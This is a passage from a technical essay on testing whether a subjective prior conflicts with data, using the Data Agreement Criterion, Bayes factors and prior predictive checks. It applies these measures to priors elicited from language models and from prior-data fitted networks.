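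Gelman and Hennig argue that a subjective prior isn't a testable statement about future observations, a view that Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* quotes and calls a misconception. The earlier recovery example supports the blog, since the doctor's prior implied a 71% forecast for the next patient, and such forecasts can prove inaccurate. Still, a conflict between the prior and the data needn't make anyone abandon a sincere belief. Evans and Moshonov accept this, but think people who rely on the analysis should know about the conflict.

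### The Data Agreement Criterion

Bousquet (2008), in *Diagnostics of prior-data agreement in applied Bayesian analysis*, proposed the Data Agreement Criterion (DAC). The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a vague benchmark prior b(θ), spread so widely that the data will dominate it.
2. Update the benchmark on the data y. The resulting posterior, b(θ|y), stands in for the data. It is what someone would believe who knew nothing beforehand and then saw the data.
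3. Compute the KL divergence of the expert's prior e(θ) from this posterior, which is the information lost by using the expert's prior in its place.
4. Compute the same divergence for the benchmark prior.
5. Divide the first divergence by the second.

$$\text{DAC}=\frac{KL[\,b(\cdot|y)\,\|\,e\,]}{KL[\,b(\cdot|y)\,\|\,b\,]}$$

A KL divergence has no natural cutoff, but the benchmark provides one. If the DAC is above 1, the expert's prior loses more information than a nearly uninformative prior, and this counts as conflict.

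For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the divergence is

$$KL=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

In an example from *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs*, the posterior that represents the data is N(0, 1), the expert's prior is N(0.5, 1) and the benchmark is N(0, 900), where the second number is the variance. The expert's divergence is 0 + 1.25/2 − 0.5 = 0.125. The benchmark has a standard deviation of 30, so its divergence is ln 30 + 1/1800 − 0.5 = 2.902. The DAC is the ratio of the two, 0.125/2.902 = 0.043, which is far below 1, so the expert's prior does not conflict with the data.

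An expert's score can exceed 1 in two ways. First, the expert's mean can be far from the data, by about 2.4 if the prior's standard deviation is 1. Second, the prior can be narrow. Even if its mean is exactly right, the score exceeds 1 when its standard deviation is less than about a third of the data's. This second kind of conflict needs careful interpretation, because an expert may legitimately know much more than a small sample can show.

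The DAC is infinite if the expert gives zero probability to any range that has positive probability under the posterior. This can easily happen with the "roulette" elicitation method if the expert leaves some bins empty.

### How the DAC relates to the Bayes factor

Another way to test an expert is to compare the marginal likelihood of the data under the expert's prior, m_e(y), with that under a benchmark prior, m_b(y). The Bayes factor for the benchmark is m_b(y)/m_e(y). A value above 1 means the data were more probable under the benchmark.

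The two approaches are closely related. By Bayes' theorem, each posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the marginal likelihood. Dividing the benchmark's version by the expert's cancels the likelihood, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{b(\theta)}{e(\theta)}=\frac{m_b(y)}{m_e(y)}\times\frac{b(\theta|y)}{e(\theta|y)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over b(θ|y) turns the left side into the difference between the two divergences in the DAC:

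$$KL[b(\cdot|y)\|e]-KL[b(\cdot|y)\|b]=\ln\frac{m_b(y)}{m_e(y)}+KL[b(\cdot|y)\|e(\cdot|y)]$$

So the difference equals the log Bayes factor for the benchmark plus the divergence between the two posteriors. In the normal example, the expert's prior makes the data about 20 times as probable as the benchmark does, so the log Bayes factor is −2.992. The expert's posterior is roughly N(0.25, 0.5), and its divergence from N(0, 1) is 0.216. The sum is −2.776, which matches 0.125 − 2.902 apart from rounding.

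The left side is positive exactly when the DAC is above 1, and the last term can't be negative. So whenever the Bayes factor favours the benchmark, the DAC also indicates conflict. The DAC is the stricter test because it can indicate conflict even when the Bayes factor doesn't favour the benchmark.

### An expert who is certain

*Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* illustrates the difference between KL divergence and marginal likelihood with an expert who is completely certain of one value, θ₀. It claims that both measures then become infinite, which makes this expert the worst possible by KL divergence and the best possible by marginal likelihood.

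The claim is right about the divergence but wrong about the marginal likelihood. If a prior puts all its probability at θ₀, averaging the likelihood over it gives the likelihood at θ₀, which is finite. For example, the doctor who was certain of a 71% recovery rate gave one recovery followed by two failures a probability of 0.71 × 0.29 × 0.29 = 0.0597, slightly less than the 0.0599 from the doctor who was unsure between 80% and 50%.

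An expert who is certain of θ₀ ranks first by marginal likelihood only if θ₀ is the value that fits the data best. With one recovery in three patients, that value is 1/3, and certainty about it gives a marginal likelihood of 0.148, the highest any prior can achieve. The measures still differ, because an expert who is certain of the best-fitting value can rank first by the Bayes factor and have an infinite DAC.

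### Four directors forecast turnover

The same paper applied both measures to four directors of a large financial institution, who forecast the average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016. The researchers had invited seven of the eleven directors at random, and four took part. Each stated a best estimate and uncertainty with the help of software that displayed the resulting distribution, so that the director could adjust it. The data covered 104 professionals, and the benchmark was uniform from 0 to 5. (The researchers transformed the figures to hide business information, so the units have no meaning.)

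A coding error spoiled the original marginal likelihoods. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*, published new ones, which the table uses.

| Expert | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | KL divergence | DAC | Probability of the data relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 2.86 | 1.12 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 5.76 | 2.26 | 0.19 |
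| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 14.8 |

Expert 4 is best and expert 3 worst by both measures, but the measures rank experts 1 and 2 in opposite orders. The divergences imply that the data supported a value of about 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Experts 1 and 2 were both too low by a similar amount, but expert 2 was more confident. The DAC penalises this heavily, because expert 2's prior puts less probability on the values that the data support. The Bayes factor slightly favours expert 2, by 1.22 to 1.

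The identity explains the reversal. Expert 2's divergence is 1.43 higher than expert 1's. This gap is the sum of −0.20 from the marginal likelihoods, which favour expert 2, and 1.63 from the divergences between posteriors, which favour expert 1.

I would be wary of reading much into the ranking even where both measures agree, since the four directors forecast a single quantity.

The average is precise because it covers 104 professionals, but each expert made only one forecast, so expert 4 may have been lucky. Cooke's calibration score avoids this problem because it uses each expert's answers about many quantities.

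According to the paper, the data were also each professional's actual turnover. If so, the quarter's average was known, and the log score or the CRPS could rank the directors' forecasts against it directly, without a posterior to represent the data.

### The choice of benchmark

The upper limit of 5 on the benchmark was, as the paper concedes, somewhat arbitrary. The researchers therefore tried other benchmarks. Dividing the divergences they report gives these DAC values:

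| Benchmark | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.26 | 0.07 |
| Uniform, −10 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.05 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The experts rank in the same order under every benchmark, but the choice of benchmark affects which of them are judged to be in conflict with the data. Expert 2 is in conflict only under the first benchmark, and a uniform benchmark from 0 to 7 would have been enough to bring that expert's DAC just below 1. Expert 3 is in conflict under all but the two vaguest benchmarks.

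The reason is clearest when there is a lot of data, because the posterior then shrinks to a narrow peak around the true value of θ. The difference between the two divergences approaches the logarithm of b(θ)/e(θ) at that value, so the DAC is above 1 if the expert's prior has a lower density there than the benchmark. A uniform benchmark from 0 to 5 has a density of 0.2, while one from 0 to 1,000 has a density of 0.001, which almost any expert's prior would exceed at the true value. With a normal benchmark, multiplying the standard deviation by ten adds about ln 10 = 2.3 to the denominator of the DAC, no matter how wide the benchmark already is.

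The Bayes factor has the same weakness. Under the vaguest benchmark in the correction, the data are about three times as probable under expert 3's prior as under the benchmark, so expert 3 is no longer in conflict. (The correction's text names expert 4 here, but expert 4 was never in conflict.) The normal benchmarks also appear to differ between the two analyses. The paper labels them N(0, 10²), N(0, 10³) and N(0, 10⁴), but the divergences fit standard deviations of 10, 100 and 1,000, while the marginal likelihoods fit variances of 10, 100 and 1,000. This doesn't affect the ranking of the experts, but the verdicts from the two analyses aren't comparable column by column.

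If the benchmark prior is infinitely wide, the ratio's denominator is undefined. *Subjective Bayesian statistics*, a report that proposes the same kind of ratio for industrial reliability, avoids this by using a minimal set of observations to turn the benchmark into a proper prior.

A benchmark that is too informative causes a different problem. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* simulated 100 observations from a standard normal distribution and found that an accurate N(0, 1) benchmark put nearly every expert in conflict with the data. When the benchmark was wrongly centred on 5, only experts who were both wrong and very confident were in conflict.

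The paper's best suggestion is to separate the benchmark's two roles. A vague prior can still produce the posterior that represents the data, while the denominator uses a meaningful prior, such as a standard forecast the expert should beat. For the directors, that could have been a distribution based on the previous year's turnover. A DAC above 1 would then mean that the company would have done better to rely on the previous year's figures.

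### Prior predictive checks

A prior predictive check needs no benchmark. The expert's prior and the statistical model together imply a probability for every possible dataset. In 1980, George Box proposed checking whether the actual data were surprising under this distribution. Evans and Moshonov apply the check only to a *minimal sufficient statistic*, the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameter. For a series of successes and failures, this is the number of successes. The p-value is the probability, under the expert's prior, of getting a summary that is at most as probable as the observed one.

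In one example, the expert's prior is Beta(5, 20), which puts most of its probability on success rates below one half. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of 0.000117, a clear conflict between the prior and the data. One success in ten gives a p-value of 0.74, which is no sign of conflict.

For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and an estimate ȳ with standard error s, the p-value is

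$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{|\bar y-\mu_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+s^2}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The denominator allows for sampling error as well as the expert's uncertainty, so a small sample has to be further from the expert's mean to count as surprising.

*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies Evans and Moshonov's version of the check to a problem in particle physics, and *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that computes such p-values for clinical trials. In Penn's example, the prior for a response rate has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Of 40 patients, 18 respond, a rate of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.079. The distance is therefore 0.10/0.127 = 0.79, and the p-value is 0.43. With the same normal approximation and a flat benchmark between 0 and 1, the DAC would be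 about 0.49, so neither measure indicates conflict.

Penn's software reports four other measures, including a KL divergence with the prior as the reference distribution, the opposite direction from the DAC. Penn warns that all five depend on the same means and standard errors, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Penn also cautions against using a threshold to make a simple accept-or-reject decision, because such checks often have too little power to support one.

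These p-values depend on how the researcher planned to collect the data. Suppose the prior is flat over success rates from 0 to 1, and the data are 99 failures and one success. If the researcher planned 100 trials, every number of successes was equally probable beforehand, and the p-value is 1. If the researcher planned to continue until the first success, the p-value is 0.01, although the posterior is the same. Evans and Moshonov explain that a flat prior isn't really neutral under the second plan, because it gives weight to rates so close to zero that a success might almost never occur.

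### Measuring how far the expert's beliefs move

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure surprise differently. They compute the KL divergence between the expert's own posterior and prior, which measures how much the data changed the expert's beliefs. They then calculate how often a change at least this large would occur if the data came from the expert's prior predictive distribution.

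The doctor who gave a probability of 0.7 to a recovery rate of 0.8, and 0.3 to a rate of 0.5, provides a small example. With three patients, there are only four possible counts:

| Recoveries | Probability under the doctor's prior | Posterior probability of the 0.8 rate | Divergence from prior to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.905 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.705 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.374 | 0.226 |
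| 0 | 0.043 | 0.130 | 0.708 |

One patient recovered, which gives a divergence of 0.226. Only zero recoveries would have changed the doctor's beliefs more, so the p-value is 0.180 + 0.043 = 0.22, and there is no conflict. Evans and Moshonov's check gives the same p-value here, because zero is also the only count less probable than one.

The DAC leads to the opposite conclusion. A benchmark with equal probabilities for the two rates has a posterior of 0.204 and 0.796. The doctor's prior diverges from this posterior by 0.526 and the benchmark diverges by 0.187, so the DAC is 2.8. Yet a doctor with an accurate prior would see one recovery or fewer in more than a fifth of such samples. Lek and Van De Schoot (2019) explain in *How the Choice of Distance Measure Influences the Detection of Prior-Data Conflict* that the DAC treats the posterior as a temporary truth and ignores how much it would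 vary from sample to sample. They therefore advise against blaming the prior for a conflict based on few data.

Nott and colleagues' criterion gives the same p-value as Evans and Moshonov's when the data and prior are both normal, but the two can differ in other cases. For a flat prior on a success rate, Evans and Moshonov's p-value is always 1 when the number of trials is fixed, but one version of Nott and colleagues' criterion indicates conflict when nearly all the trials succeed or nearly all fail. Nott and colleagues admit that this seems strange.

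Lek and Van De Schoot also tested whether either method depends on the KL divergence. They simulated 50, 100 or 200 trials with a true success rate of 0.5 and gave the experts beta priors with many means and degrees of certainty. Replacing the KL divergence with twelve other distance measures changed the DAC's verdicts for a wide range of priors. The Jeffreys divergence was especially lenient, and the Kolmogorov distance was especially strict. The verdicts from Nott and colleagues' criterion mostly stayed the same, except with one measure that worked poorly.

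This makes sense because a p-value depends only on how a measure orders the possible datasets, while the DAC depends on the sizes of two distances. Lek and Van De Schoot recommend keeping the KL divergence in the DAC unless it causes computational problems. They note that their simulation covers only one type of model.

### Detecting conflict and ranking experts

The measures can give very different results for the same prior. The next table uses the normal example again, in which the data are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the benchmark has a standard deviation of 30.

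| Expert's prior | DAC | Probability of the data relative to the benchmark | Prior predictive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.043 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 16 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Certain of 0.5 | Infinite | 26 | 0.62 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| The benchmark itself | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

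A prior predictive p-value or Nott and colleagues' criterion seems best for detecting conflict, because both allow for sampling error without depending on an arbitrary benchmark. But p-values are unsuitable for ranking experts, because a high p-value isn't evidence that the expert knows anything. Any sufficiently vague prior will get a high one, and in the table the benchmark has the highest possible p-value.

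Either the KL divergence or the marginal likelihood can be used to rank experts. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* favors the divergence because it penalizes overconfidence more. But the divergence also gives experts a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Suppose an expert's actual belief is N(0, 1), and the data will provide an estimate with a standard error of 1. Under the expert's belief, the estimate has a variance of 2, so an honest report has an expected divergence of (1 + 2)/2 − 0.5 = 1. Reporting a variance of 3 instead lowers it to ln √3 + 3/6 − 0.5 = 0.55. In general, the best report adds twice the sampling variance to the expert's actual variance, so the divergence isn't a proper score for experts.

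The marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem. Its negative logarithm is the log score of the expert's forecast for the whole dataset. This equals the sum of the log scores for the observations one at a time, which matters for systems without a stated prior. The log score is proper, so experts do best by reporting their actual beliefs. An overconfident expert can still win by luck on a single quantity, as the DAC's defenders fear, but asking about more quantities fixes that, because a confident expert who is often wrong soon accumulates large penalties. The choice between the two measures hardly matters when the data are plentiful compared with the experts' uncertainty, since the divergence between posteriors shrinks towards zero and the two rankings converge.

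The DAC is still useful as a second check when an expert's prior is much narrower than the data can justify, which the p-values don't detect at all. Anyone who uses it to decide whether a prior conflicts with the data should show the result under several benchmarks. For models with many parameters, *Detecting Prior-Data Disagreement in Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling* (2022) found in a simulation with 49 sets of priors that the DAC was easy to compute but didn't capture how the priors for different parameters interact. The Bayes factor did, but it became hard to compute with larger samples. Comparing several sets of priors was more informative than testing one alone.

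## Testing the priors that language models write down

A language model will write down a prior when asked, and a statistician can test it with the measures in the previous section, much as they would test a human expert's prior.

### From a question to a distribution

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the statistical model and the parameter. "The recovery rate" is too vague. The analyst has to specify the patients, the treatment and the follow-up period, and state that each patient recovers independently with probability θ.
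2. Describe the problem to the language model without showing it any data, and ask for a named distribution with its parameters, such as Beta(a, b).
3. Check that the answer is valid and that it describes the right quantity.
4. Compare the distribution with the data.

Validity is easy to check for a named distribution. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) has the language model output only the parameters, so any positive a and b give a proper beta distribution. When he told Gemini 2.5 that he had no information about a coin, it gave Beta(1, 1), which is flat. When he said he was "quite confident" that the coin was fair, it gave Beta(5, 5). That prior is equivalent to only ten flips and puts 90% of its probability between about 0.25 and 0.75, which is a wide range for someone so confident.

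Checking that the distribution describes the right quantity is harder. Selby and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a prior on a randomly selected person's systolic blood pressure, and it gave a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. That distribution describes how much people differ. A prior for the population's average blood pressure should be much narrower, and an analyst who confuses the two will get a meaningless result.

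### Twelve recoveries in twenty patients

Suppose a language model states Beta(40, 10) for a recovery rate. The mean is 80%, and about 90% of the probability lies between 70% and 89%. Then 12 of 20 patients recover. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of k recoveries among n patients is

$$m(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}$$

where B is the beta function, which statistical software computes. For Beta(40, 10) this gives 0.0334. A uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 20 equally probable, so it gives 1/21, or 0.0476. The data are therefore 0.70 times as probable under the stated prior as under the uniform one.

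The model's prior did slightly worse than an uninformative prior, but a Bayes factor of 1.4 is very weak evidence. The prior predictive p-value is 0.083, which is the total probability of the counts at least as improbable as the observed one (12 or fewer, or exactly 20). Penn's software also converts p-values to bits of surprise. This one is 3.6 bits, which is as surprising as getting between three and four heads in a row with a fair coin. The DAC is 6.1, which would count as a serious conflict, but with only 20 patients the other two measures deserve more weight.

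The result also depends on how confident the model was:

| Stated prior | Weight in patients | Probability of the data relative to uniform | Mean after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 59% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Beta(40, 10) | 50 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Beta(400, 100) | 500 | 0.49 | 79% |

The last three priors all have a mean of 80%. The test can barely distinguish them with so few patients, yet they lead to quite different conclusions about the treatment. More data would help. For example, if 120 of 200 patients had recovered, the data would have been only 10% as probable under Beta(40, 10) as under the uniform prior.

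### December weather in 25 cities

Selby and colleagues tested priors against weather records. They asked several language models for distributions of daily December temperature and rainfall in 25 large and small cities around the world. They then estimated how many real observations a simple statistical model would need to predict the weather as well as the language model's prior did. The simple model was a normal distribution for temperature and an exponential one for rainfall. The researchers kept half of the records for testing and repeatedly drew small training samples from the other half.

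The answer is an *effective sample size*, the number of observations that the prior is worth. For temperature, a short calculation shows how it works. Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of σ and the prior's mean is wrong by d degrees. The prior's expected squared error is σ² + d². The average of n independent days has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/n. The two are equal when

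$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If σ is 4 degrees, a prior wrong by 1 degree is worth 16 days of observations, one wrong by 2 degrees is worth 4 days, and one wrong by 4 degrees is worth 1 day.

In many cases, the language models' priors were worth essentially nothing, because the simple model beat them with only two observations, the minimum. Priors for some of the larger cities did better, perhaps because more has been written about those cities. Priors for English-speaking countries had no strong advantage. The published comparison uses mean squared error, which normally depends only on the central forecast, so it is a poor test of whether the distributions had the right width. The log score or the CRPS, which the researchers propose as alternatives, would test that better.

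In a separate experiment on stated confidence, Selby and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 25 questions about proportions, in fields such as healthcare, education and marketing, and collected beta priors for them from several models. A beta prior carries roughly as much weight as α + β observations. GPT-4's priors were consistently more confident than those of the Llama models, and Mistral 7B occasionally set α to 1,000 or more. With a prior of Beta(1000, 250), seeing 12 of 20 patients recover would lower the expected recovery rate only from 80% to 79.7%.

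The models' confidence didn't vary clearly between fields. If it reflected knowledge, a model would probably be more confident on some topics than others, so confidence seems to depend more on the model than on the question. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Heart disease and concrete

*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model (called 4o-mini in the main text and o4-mini in the abstract) on two public datasets. One relates heart disease to six variables, such as age, sex and cholesterol. The other relates concrete's strength to its age and seven ingredients.

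Each language model received a description of the variables and the regression model. It had to propose two sets of normal priors on the coefficients, one "moderately informative" and one "weakly informative". It also had to justify every number and give a confidence level for each set. All three language models gave the moderate set 60% or 65%.

To measure agreement, the researchers computed the maximum-likelihood estimate of each coefficient, which is the value that makes the data most probable. They approximated its sampling distribution with a normal curve and calculated the KL divergence of the prior from that curve. This is close to the numerator of the DAC, because with plenty of data the curve nearly matches the posterior from a vague prior. These are the average divergences, where lower is better:

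| Prior set | Heart disease | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, moderate | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| Claude, weak | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Gemini, moderate | 4.04 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, weak | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, moderate | 2.38 | 22.50 |
| ChatGPT, weak | 4.19 | 3.73 |

The moderate priors had the right sign for every variable, but their widths were often wrong. ChatGPT's moderate priors for concrete were far too narrow, with a divergence of 68 for fine aggregate (sand). Its weak priors were far too wide. A normal prior with the right mean has a divergence of 1.07 if it is about five times as wide as the estimate's distribution, and 4.19 if it is over 100 times as wide. Only Claude's weak priors indicated the direction of each effect. ChatGPT and Gemini centred theirs on zero, even though their moderate priors had the right signs.

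Riegler and colleagues suggest that the language models were overconfident about the coefficients and also about which set was better. The evidence for the second claim is mixed, since the moderate set did worse in only three of the six comparisons in the table.

The averages also hide large differences between variables. Gemini's moderate set for heart disease has a divergence of 18 for sex and an average of 1.25 for the other five variables. ChatGPT's weak priors are wide enough to serve as a vague benchmark, so dividing a moderate prior's divergence by that of the weak prior for the same variable gives a rough DAC. By that standard, all three models' moderate priors for sex conflict with the heart disease data, and none of their moderate priors for the other variables do. In the concrete data, six of ChatGPT's eight moderate priors conflict, one of Claude's does, and none of Gemini's do.

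The priors had little effect on predictions. With the language models' priors, Brier scores for heart disease ranged from 0.1737 to 0.1749, compared with 0.1753 for ordinary logistic regression, and no improvement was statistically significant. Even ChatGPT's moderate priors for the concrete dataset raised the typical prediction error only from 10.49 to 10.60. Both datasets are large enough to overwhelm almost any prior, so a fair test of the priors' usefulness needs small samples.

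### Newer models and small samples

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran such a test with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. They asked for a mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, fitted the regression to as few as 20 observations, and measured its errors on the rest. They repeated this for 100 random splits of each dataset. The comparison was with the best of several standard priors, all centred on zero, most of which let the data determine their width. These are the results with 20 observations:

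| Dataset | Error with best standard prior | Error with language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Gemini supplied the prior for New York and Claude supplied the others. A few extreme houses caused the poor result on the real California data. With test points outside the training data's range removed, Claude's prior did best, at 0.686 against 0.705. The benefit also shrinks quickly with more data. In New York, it fell to 2.2% with 50 observations and disappeared by 100.

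Zou and Liu then tested Gemini's priors on 18 more problems, chosen by a rule they had written beforehand. With 20 observations, the priors clearly reduced error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They increased error by more than 5% on four others, with a largest increase of 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated.

The widths of the language models' intervals were as unreliable as in the older studies. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset. Zou and Liu also cite *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, in which 95% intervals from eleven models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time.

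One remedy is to keep the language model's mean but choose the width that gives the highest marginal likelihood on the data. Zou and Liu tried this on a problem with randomly generated coefficients, where the language model's knowledge was bound to mislead. The damage to the log score fell from 0.095 to 0.023. On the first three datasets in the table, however, the language model's own width gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than the fitted width did. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) also replaces the stated scale, using cross-validation to try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. These are sensible ways to use a language model's prior, but the data used to set its width can't also provide an independent test of it.

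Asking again doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts, and the two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. If an analyst combined 20 answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, as if they came from independent experts, the resulting prior would have a standard deviation of 0.07 but the same error as a single answer.

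### Agreement through recall

A language model's training data may include the data that the analyst uses to test the model. In that case its distribution isn't really a prior, as Selby and colleagues point out.

Suppose a language model's only information about the treatment is a published report on the 20 patients. It could reasonably output the prior Beta(13, 9), which is the uniform prior updated on 12 recoveries and 8 failures. This prior makes the same patients' data 2.7 times as probable as the uniform prior does, and its DAC is exactly 0, the best possible score. An analyst who then updated it on those patients would get Beta(25, 17), as if there had been 40 patients instead of 20.

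Language models can recognise some well-known datasets. Selby and colleagues showed three models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column names, and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 recognised six, Gemini 1.5 Pro five and Llama 2 70B two. The heart disease and concrete datasets that Riegler and colleagues used have been public since 1989 and 1998, so the models they tested may have seen them in training. But many of the magnitudes in those models' priors were wrong, which suggests that the models weren't simply repeating known coefficients.

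Researchers have tried several designs to rule out recall:

- *Data from after training.* Zou and Liu's New York dataset contains 1,434 house sales from 20 May to 30 June 2026, which the model can't have seen. Its prior still helped. This rules out recall of individual sales, but not of older studies that found similar relationships. For a human expert, that would count as ordinary knowledge.
- *Hidden names.* When Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. The useful information therefore came from the names, but this could be understanding or memory.
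- *Shuffled descriptions.* For the New York data, they gave Gemini neutral column names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 shuffles, the prior followed the descriptions. A model that had memorised the coefficients by column would not have done this.
- *Newly generated problems.* They simulated data from three known formulas, including one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described the setting without giving the formula. Gemini's means had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the correct coefficients, and it gave exactly zero for every irrelevant variable. The magnitudes were again wrong. The model may have remembered the formulas from textbooks, but it can't have remembered these coefficients, which depend on the ranges that Zou and Liu chose.
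- *Unpublished statistics.* *OpenEstimate* (2025) asks for priors on statistics that its researchers derived from large datasets, such as PitchBook's data on companies. A newly calculated figure is less likely to appear in training text than a published one.

Data from after a language model's training seem the best choice where they exist, since they require the fewest assumptions about what the model remembers. Most of the other evidence from Zou and Liu comes from one small model, so that work would be worth repeating on larger models.

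### The analyst's part in the verdict

The analyst chooses the likelihood and usually the family of distributions, and either choice can change the result of the test. In the recovery example, the likelihood treats the 20 patients as independent. Suppose they were ten pairs of relatives, and both members of a pair always had the same outcome. The data would then amount to 6 recoveries in 10, which is 1.02 times as probable under Beta(40, 10) as under the uniform prior, so the slight evidence against the language model's prior would disappear.

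The choice of distribution family matters when a single named distribution can't represent the evidence in the model's training data. Suppose that evidence supports a 70% chance that the treatment works, with recovery rates described by Beta(40, 10), and a 30% chance that it doesn't, with rates described by Beta(25, 25). If the analyst asks for a single beta distribution, the model might report only Beta(40, 10), which makes the data 0.70 times as probable as the uniform prior does, as calculated earlier. The full mixture would make the data 1.2 times as probable. Huang therefore lets the language model specify a mixture of normal distributions, and *OpenEstimate* lets it choose the family.

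The meaning of a regression coefficient depends on which other variables the regression includes. Suppose two features of a house have a correlation of 0.8, all variables are standardized, and only the first feature affects the price, with a coefficient of 0.5. The second feature's coefficient is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in a regression without the first, because the two tend to occur together, but 0 in a regression with both. A language model that states 0.4 for the regression with both is right about how prices vary with the second feature but wrong about the coefficient. Zou and Liu found that the models often made this mistake and that rewording the prompt didn't fix it. On the partly simulated California data, the mistake accounts for 97% of the squared distance between the stated and true coefficients.

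The regression can also be wrong. Concrete gains strength quickly in its first weeks and then levels off, but Riegler and colleagues fitted a straight line over ages of up to a year. All three language models did poorly on the coefficient for age, and it is unclear what a good prior for that slope would have been. In their heart disease data, 46% of the patients had the disease, far more than in the general population, so a prior based on population studies could conflict with the data and still be accurate for the population.

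Analysts can limit their influence on the result by fixing the likelihood and the family before they see the language model's answer, and by repeating the test under at least one plausible alternative. If the verdict changes, as it does with the pairs of relatives, the data don't support a firm conclusion about the prior.

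## Whether a learned system has a prior to test

A language model can output Beta(40, 10) as its prior for a recovery rate, and a statistician can test that distribution against data. The result is informative about the model's predictions only if those predictions follow from the distribution. The model's forecasts for individual patients could instead be consistent with a different prior, or with none.

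### What the measures assume

The prior-data agreement measures make up to four assumptions:

1. There is a parameter, such as a recovery rate, within a statistical model that everyone accepts.
2. The expert has one probability density over that parameter.
3. The expert fixed the density before seeing the data and without their help.
4. The expert updates by Bayes' rule. Nott and colleagues' criterion needs this because it uses the expert's own posterior, but the DAC and the prior predictive check don't.

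An interviewer can make sure that a human expert meets the first three. Learned systems vary a lot.

*Prior-data fitted networks* are the most favourable case because their training starts from a stated prior. *α-PFN* (2026) describes the method, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developer specifies a prior over the processes that could generate data and draws many artificial datasets from it. The network learns to predict the rest of each dataset from part of it. It then makes predictions on real datasets in the same way, without further training.

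Suppose the developer uses the prior from the recovery example, so that patients recover at a rate of 0.8 in 70% of the simulated hospitals and 0.5 in the other 30%. Among hospitals where the first patient recovered and the next two did not, 61% of fourth patients recover. Because the log score is proper, a network trained with it on patient outcomes alone, without the recovery rates, gets its best expected score by forecasting 0.61. The doctor would make the same forecast from the same data.

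The simulator therefore has an agreed parameter and one density over it, even though the network outputs neither. That density also implies priors that the developer may never have examined, as *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out. For instance, if two treatments have independent recovery rates, each uniform between 0 and 1, the rates have a 19% chance of differing by less than 0.1. A uniform prior on the difference would make that chance 10%. The density is at least fixed independently of the data, since the network trains only on artificial datasets and can't have memorized real patients. The network is trained to perform Bayesian updating, though it only approximates it.

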